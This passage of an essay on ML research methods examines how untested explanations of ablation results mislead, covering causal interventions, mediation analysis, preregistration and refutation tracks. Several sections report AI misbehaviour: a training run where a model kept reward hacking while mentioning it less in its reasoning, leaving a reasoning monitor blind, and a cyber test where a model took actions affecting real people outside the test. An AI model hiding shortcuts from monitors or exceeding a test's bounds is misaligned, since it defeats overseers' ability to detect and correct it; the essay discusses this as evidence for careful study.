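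The experiment's findings apply only partly to researchers. Its participants had two short stories about a subject they knew little about, and no way to investigate further. Researchers can run more tests, but unlike the participants, they have reputations to protect. A field can also correct a belief that some of its members never abandon, because people with no stake in it can check it, as Santurkar and colleagues did with the 2015 explanation.

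### Irrelevant detail can make a bad explanation satisfying

Readers also need to tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this ability in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), using short descriptions of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, which was irrelevant to the logic of either explanation.

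In the first experiment, 81 people without training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The added sentence hardly changed the ratings of good explanations but raised those of bad ones by 0.89 points, enough to move them from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. Participants still preferred good explanations, but the gap shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. The irrelevant detail also swayed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

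Later studies have replicated the main result. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, brain images did not raise them further, and students who were better at analytical thinking were no less susceptible. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found a broader effect in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016). People preferred explanations that mentioned a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation, even when the added information was irrelevant.

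A paper that attributes a gain to changing distributions or the geometry of the loss may benefit in a similar way, since these terms seem to describe something deeper than a score. Eriksson's experiment in *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012) is closer to this case. People with postgraduate degrees rated research abstracts, some of which included an equation that made no sense in context. The equation raised ratings on average, but not among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

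Expertise therefore seems to help, and machine learning researchers should be harder to impress with mathematics than most people. It is uncertain how much this protects them, because a reviewer who knows optimizers well may know little about preference training. None of these experiments used machine learning papers. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same method and ablation table, add an untested explanation for one group, and compare how the groups rate the evidence.

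### An explanation is also a forecast

Lipton and Steinhardt advise authors to ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. Anyone who uses a method in a new setting has to rely on an explanation in this way, because the original score covers only the original setting. For example, the rival explanations for component A imply that it should help in different networks.

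A wrong forecast about training speed usually does little harm, because the engineer adds the component, sees no improvement and removes it. In alignment, developers often want to know how a model will behave when it is more capable, or when nobody is checking. They may not be able to test those conditions safely, and a failure may not be visible. They then have to rely more on the explanation of why the model behaved well in the tests.

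### Cheating less or saying less

Google came across an example while investigating reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Developers often look for reward hacking in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was not part of any released model, and Cheng (2026) reproduces the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

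| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who saw only the first row could conclude that the penalty had made the model cheat less. The same figure would appear if the model were cheating as much as before but writing about it less. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning should remain about as reliable in the first case, but in the second it will miss more and more of the cheating while its results suggest an improvement.

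The other two rows support the second explanation. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, in line with the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. At the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only 10 per cent. The 61 per cent fall in hacking-related words would then be much larger than the fall in mentioned hacks, perhaps because the model used fewer such words each time. These counts are rough because the features are only an indirect sign of hacking.

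Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions, although it comes from only two runs. It does not explain the 26 per cent rise, which could happen in any run where shortcuts earn a reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

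A similar ambiguity affects tests of behaviour. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organizations outside the test. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. The improvement would be expected to carry over to ordinary use only if it came from training.

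### Why the risk from a model is low

Why a risk is low also affects how long it will stay low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It made separate claims about whether the models had strong hidden capabilities, whether they were severely misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

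Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

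To see why the reason matters, write the risk as

P(harm) = P(misaligned) × P(capable enough) × P(safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. The two sets of figures below are invented and give the same risk today.

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk because of limited capability | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
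| Low risk because of alignment | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 0.8 probability of being capable enough, the risk rises to 8 per cent in the first case and 0.4 per cent in the second. A developer who credited the low risk to alignment training, when the real reason was limited capability, would underestimate the later risk by a factor of 20.

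METR's explanation is also a judgement, not the result of an experiment that varied capability and alignment separately. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

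Anthropic lists several of the same uncertainties as limitations of its own report. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

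## What evidence a claim about mechanism needs

People who use an explanation to predict how a system will behave need evidence for the explanation itself, beyond the score it explains. Philosophers of science have described this evidence fairly precisely, and much of it takes only a few more runs to collect than an ordinary ablation study.

### Interventions that change one thing

The philosopher James Woodward treats a cause as something that a person could, in principle, use to change its effect. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms. But turning the needle by hand does not bring one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention that can test whether X causes Y:

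1. The intervention alone sets the value of X.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that brings about the intervention affects Y by another route.
4. It leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those that lie between X and Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. If patients recover because they expect a useless drug to work, giving them the drug helped, even though the chemical did nothing. Someone who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer's needle violates the third.

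A careful ablation of component A can meet all four conditions as a test of A, but it usually fails the second condition as a test of the redundancy explanation, because A may also affect the score in other ways.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver argued that a part belongs to a mechanism, roughly, when changing the part changes what the whole system does and putting the whole system to work changes what the part does. Neuroscientists test for this by disabling a brain region, stimulating it, and recording from it while an animal performs a task. Machine learning researchers can run equivalent tests on a mediator.

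### Five tests of an explanation

The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, although a careful version of one can provide better evidence than a careless version of the next.

| Test | Applied to component A | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the mediator | Check that redundancy falls when A is added | Redundancy may not affect the score |
| Keep the component but block the mediator | Keep A and force redundancy back up | The blocking may do other damage |
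| Produce the mediator without the component | Reduce redundancy by another method | A may work by a different route |
| Compare with a matched control | Replace A with a placebo term | The placebo may differ in some other way that matters |
| Predict where the method should fail | Try A in a network with little redundancy | A rival explanation may predict the same failure |

Measuring the mediator is more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming it. If adding component A does not reduce redundancy, then reducing redundancy cannot be how A helps. If redundancy does fall, that is only weak evidence for the explanation, because adding a component changes many quantities at once.

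Researchers who block the mediator need to do so both with and without the component being tested. Suppose component A raises the score from 82 to 84, and the proposed explanation is that it reduces redundancy. If forcing redundancy up lowers the scores to 80 without A and 82 with it, A still adds 2 points, so it must work some other way. If both scores fall to 80, A's advantage has gone, as the explanation predicts. A researcher who blocked the mediator only in the system with A would see a lower score in both cases and could not tell whether A's advantage had gone. The noise test of batch normalization was easy to interpret because most of the benefit remained.

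Producing the mediator on its own shows whether it is enough for a gain of that size. The reward for length alone passed this test, but that doesn't prove the learned reward model raised win rates in the same way. This test works best alongside blocking the mediator, which shows whether the gain depends on it.

A matched control copies everything about the component except the feature that supposedly matters. Random rewards served as this kind of control for rewards based on correct answers, and one Qwen model kept most of its gain when trained on them. For component A, researchers could shuffle the training examples separately for each unit before calculating the redundancy penalty, then scale the penalty to match the original's strength. The penalty would have the same form in the code but would no longer measure whether two units carry the same information.

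Predicting a failure is the most demanding test of an explanation if rival explanations predict something different. If A helps by steadying the early steps of training, it should work equally well in networks with and without redundancy. The smoothness explanation of batch normalization failed this kind of test in a 20-layer network.

### How much of a gain passes through the mediator

Causal inference also provides a way to say how much of a gain the mediator accounts for. Let Y(a, m) be the outcome when the component is on (a = 1) or off (a = 0) and the mediator has the value m. Let M(a) be the value the mediator would take in each case. The indirect effect is

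E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect is the average change in the outcome when the component stays off and the mediator changes to the value it would have with the component on.

Suppose preference training raises a model's win rate from 50 to 60 per cent and its average answer length from 200 to 240 words. Researchers then make the original model write each answer at the length the trained model would have used, and it wins 58 per cent of comparisons. The indirect effect through length is 8 points, which leaves 2 points for everything else.

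They could also hold the trained model's answers at the old length. The invented figures below include that case.

| | Length without training | Length with training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50% | 58% |
| Trained model | 55% | 60% |

In the trained model, the extra length adds only 5 points. Training and length partly substitute for each other, as two components can in an ablation. By the definition above, length accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, but its share would be 50 per cent if researchers started from the trained model, so they need to say which starting point they used.

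Researchers often can't set the mediator and have to estimate its effect from answers they already have. If training adds 40 words, and each extra word goes with a win rate 0.2 points higher, they multiply the two and get 8 points. This calculation relies on several identification assumptions:

- No hidden factor influences both which models receive training and how long or how good their answers are. Researchers can ensure this by running an experiment.
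- No hidden common cause affects both length and the win rate.
- Training does not itself change a common cause of length and the win rate.

The second assumption is the most important and the easiest to overlook. A model's answers may be both longer and better on subjects where it has more knowledge. Part of the 0.2 points per word would then be due to knowledge. If length itself adds only 0.05 points per word, the indirect effect is 2 points and the other 8 come from elsewhere. Running the training as a proper experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of knowledge, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from inside a language model, where activity in one layer may predict refusals only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both.

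The third assumption fails if, for instance, training makes answers more detailed, and the added detail makes them both longer and more likely to win votes. Simply measuring detail and adjusting for it would not solve this, because some of the effect of training passes through detail.

Machine learning researchers have an advantage over medical researchers, who cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Machine learning researchers can give the same prompt to the trained and untrained models, measure the length of each answer, and then set the length themselves. They therefore no longer have to assume that length and quality share no hidden cause. They must still change length without changing anything else, which is Woodward's second condition. For example, telling a model to write 240 words may also make it more thorough.

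### Matched controls inside language models

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, October 2026) shows how much can go wrong in even a small ablation. Huang wanted to find which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads mattered for a copying task. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth.

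Huang found that existing code for switching off a head acted too late, after the network had mixed the heads' outputs, and corrected it to act before the mixing. The two versions gave almost unrelated estimates of each head's importance, with a correlation of 0.057. They shared none of their top five heads, so an explanation of what the original top five do would have been about the wrong heads.

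Using accuracy as the score was also a problem. In arithmetic, accuracy was already zero and could not fall. The model got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, but it could become less confident without losing accuracy as long as the right word remained the most likely. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model gave to the right answer, which can fall in both cases.

Huang chose the top five heads using 100 copying examples and measured their effect on 100 others, which avoids inflating the effect by picking the best of many. Disabling one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, making that word about a third less likely. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers. None of 1,000 sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

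These heads clearly mattered, but perhaps not for copying in particular. Huang subtracted the harm that disabling them did to arithmetic from the harm it did to copying, and about 8 per cent of random sets of heads then scored at least as high, rising to about 27 per cent in a larger repeat with 500 examples. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, did pass this test. Setting a head's output to zero also creates internal activity that the model never encountered in training, so part of the effect may come from the disruption itself. Huang did not try gentler replacements, such as the head's average output.

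A random control can still be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what led to that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

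Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that represented which option the expert had named. In the strongest case, altering activity along this direction changed the explanation more than altering it along a random direction with similar geometry, on all three seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Without the scrambled-label control, a researcher could have concluded that the model uses information about the expert's choice when it explains itself.

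The scrambled version is a better placebo because it went through the same fitting procedure as the real one. None of the apparent successes in the three main models passed its matched control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activity by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish the mechanism, since the models could use the information through an untested route. The same caution applies when an explanation of an ablation fails a control, because failing to confirm a mechanism is weaker evidence against it than showing that the gain survives without it.

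### Stating assumptions and registering predictions

Researchers could run these tests voluntarily, but several groups have proposed rules that would make them more common. Lin and Liu want any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section.
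4. For each main assumption, test it, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For component A, the list would include the assumption that A affects the score only by reducing redundancy. Writing that down would make it obvious that the ablation had not tested it. Authors would need to add perhaps a page of text, plus an experiment if they choose to run one. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from economics, where stating assumptions has given critics something definite to attack, though it has not ended disputes. No machine learning conference appears to have adopted the rule, so there is no evidence yet that it improves papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the section with standard phrases, and they suggest guidance to help reviewers recognize this.

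Preregistration means recording a prediction and an analysis plan before seeing the results. Psychology journals have extended this with registered reports, which they accept or reject based only on the question and methods. Bell and Kampman point out that such early feedback should appeal to machine learning researchers as computing costs rise, since reviewers can spot a bad design before anyone pays to run the experiment.

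Machine learning has tried pre-registration on a small scale. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues describe a process in which reviewers judge a proposal without results and the authors run the experiments after acceptance. The workshop followed a small computer vision trial in 2019 and a pilot at NeurIPS in 2020. The pilot's volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 papers. The computer science index dblp lists only three papers in the 2021 volume, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, and no later volume. In language research, *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned pre-registration.

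Filling in a preregistration template does not guarantee that researchers will follow it. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) asked six doctoral students to use a two-stage template while building a model to predict depression in teenagers. The students recorded the problem before training and the final model before testing. All but one saw clear value in the template, but when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the reported score. The template registers outcomes, metrics and baselines, so a version for explanations would also need an entry for the mechanism and the result that would count against it.

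In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) had an AI agent test whether ideas from physics could make language models smaller. Lu worried that researchers could find a physical analogy for almost any feature of a trained model once they had seen it, so the programme published time-stamped predictions before running the tests. One prediction was that attention falls off exponentially with distance, which would let a model ignore distant words with little loss of quality, but ignoring them raised perplexity by 96 per cent.

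Of the 18 studies the programme has concluded, 17 were negative, though Lu had expected most of the main ideas to pass. Under the usual reporting habits, readers might have seen only the successful study, with a confident physical explanation attached.

The programme also shows that preregistration doesn't protect against faulty measurement. Lu later discovered that, in some of the data, an average of 84 per cent of the positions were padding. After Lu corrected this, a correlation that had passed its registered test fell from 0.52 to 0.05. Lu also found no evidence that a program meant to block papers without a registered prediction had ever been switched on. Only the time stamps made it possible to check the order of events.

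### Publishing refutations and admitting ignorance

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that the main conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own review standards and a link from each critique to the paper it criticizes. They chose a broader name than "reproducibility" because a result can be correct and repeatable even if its explanation is wrong. Many ablation results explained post hoc would fit this description.

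Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their case for a separate track for critiques rests largely on anecdotes. In one, a researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a paper about it. In another, a published critique received 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticized. Conferences already accept some critiques, including the one by Santurkar and colleagues on batch normalization, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers have a harder time in review, often because the reviewers don't care about the work being criticized.

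A new track would take up reviewers' time, which is already scarce. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. The track could also encourage hostile or trivial attacks, and refutations can be wrong. Critics of one method for making image classifiers harder to fool had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose giving the original authors a formal chance to respond.

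NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers but has not adopted it. The nearest thing so far is an experimental reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which opens on 6 December, so the track has no results yet. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers both successful and failed attempts to repeat published findings from 2025 onwards, provided that the journal TMLR has accepted them first. Reproducibility must be the central focus, so a paper that confirmed a gain and refuted only the explanation might not qualify.

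Authors can also say that they do not know. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested several ways of adding a gate to a standard transformer layer. A gate lets one signal control how much of another gets through. Some of the variants improved the model, but Shazeer credited their success to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation.

The admission took no computing time, and it did not stop people from using the method. SwiGLU, one of the variants, became a common choice in large language models. But Shazeer was already famous as one of the transformer's inventors, and he released the paper online without going through a conference. Reviewers might respond less favorably to a student who wrote the same sentence. Admitting that the cause is unknown also doesn't help engineers predict where the method will stop working, though a wrong explanation would be worse.

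### The cost at large scale

One objection is that nobody can afford such tests on the largest models, where a single training run may use most of a developer's budget. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that experiments that change a model's internal activity need many runs and often need people to interpret the outputs.

Some of the tests take very little extra work. Researchers can record a mediator during a run they had already planned. In the GPT-2 study, all the random and layer-matched controls reused measurements that Huang had already made, and the whole main experiment took about 200 seconds on one computer without a GPU. Lu's four main pilot studies each took between about 8 minutes and 3.4 hours. Setting the length of a model's answers requires no training.

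Tests that need new training runs can use smaller models. A basic comparison requires two systems, the baseline and the full method. Blocking the mediator in both adds two more, and producing the mediator without the component and training a placebo version add one each, for a total of six. With eight seeds each, that makes 48 runs. If a small model needs a thousandth of the computation of the large one, all 48 runs together use less than 5 per cent of the computation of one large run.

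Small models can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scale models of natural events sometimes fail because processes missing from the model become important at full size. Neural networks have the same problem. For example, batch normalization affected smoothness differently in 20-layer and 32-layer networks. Developers can reduce the risk by testing at several sizes, writing down what the explanation implies for the large model before training it, and then checking that prediction.

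This still leaves some explanations untested at full scale, particularly for behaviour that only appears in large models. But a developer who can do only one large run has not done an ablation at that size either, so the claim that the component helps there is also an extrapolation. Authors can limit their claims to the sizes they tested. Lu, for example, limits the finding that attention does not fall off as predicted to models with up to about 350 million parameters.
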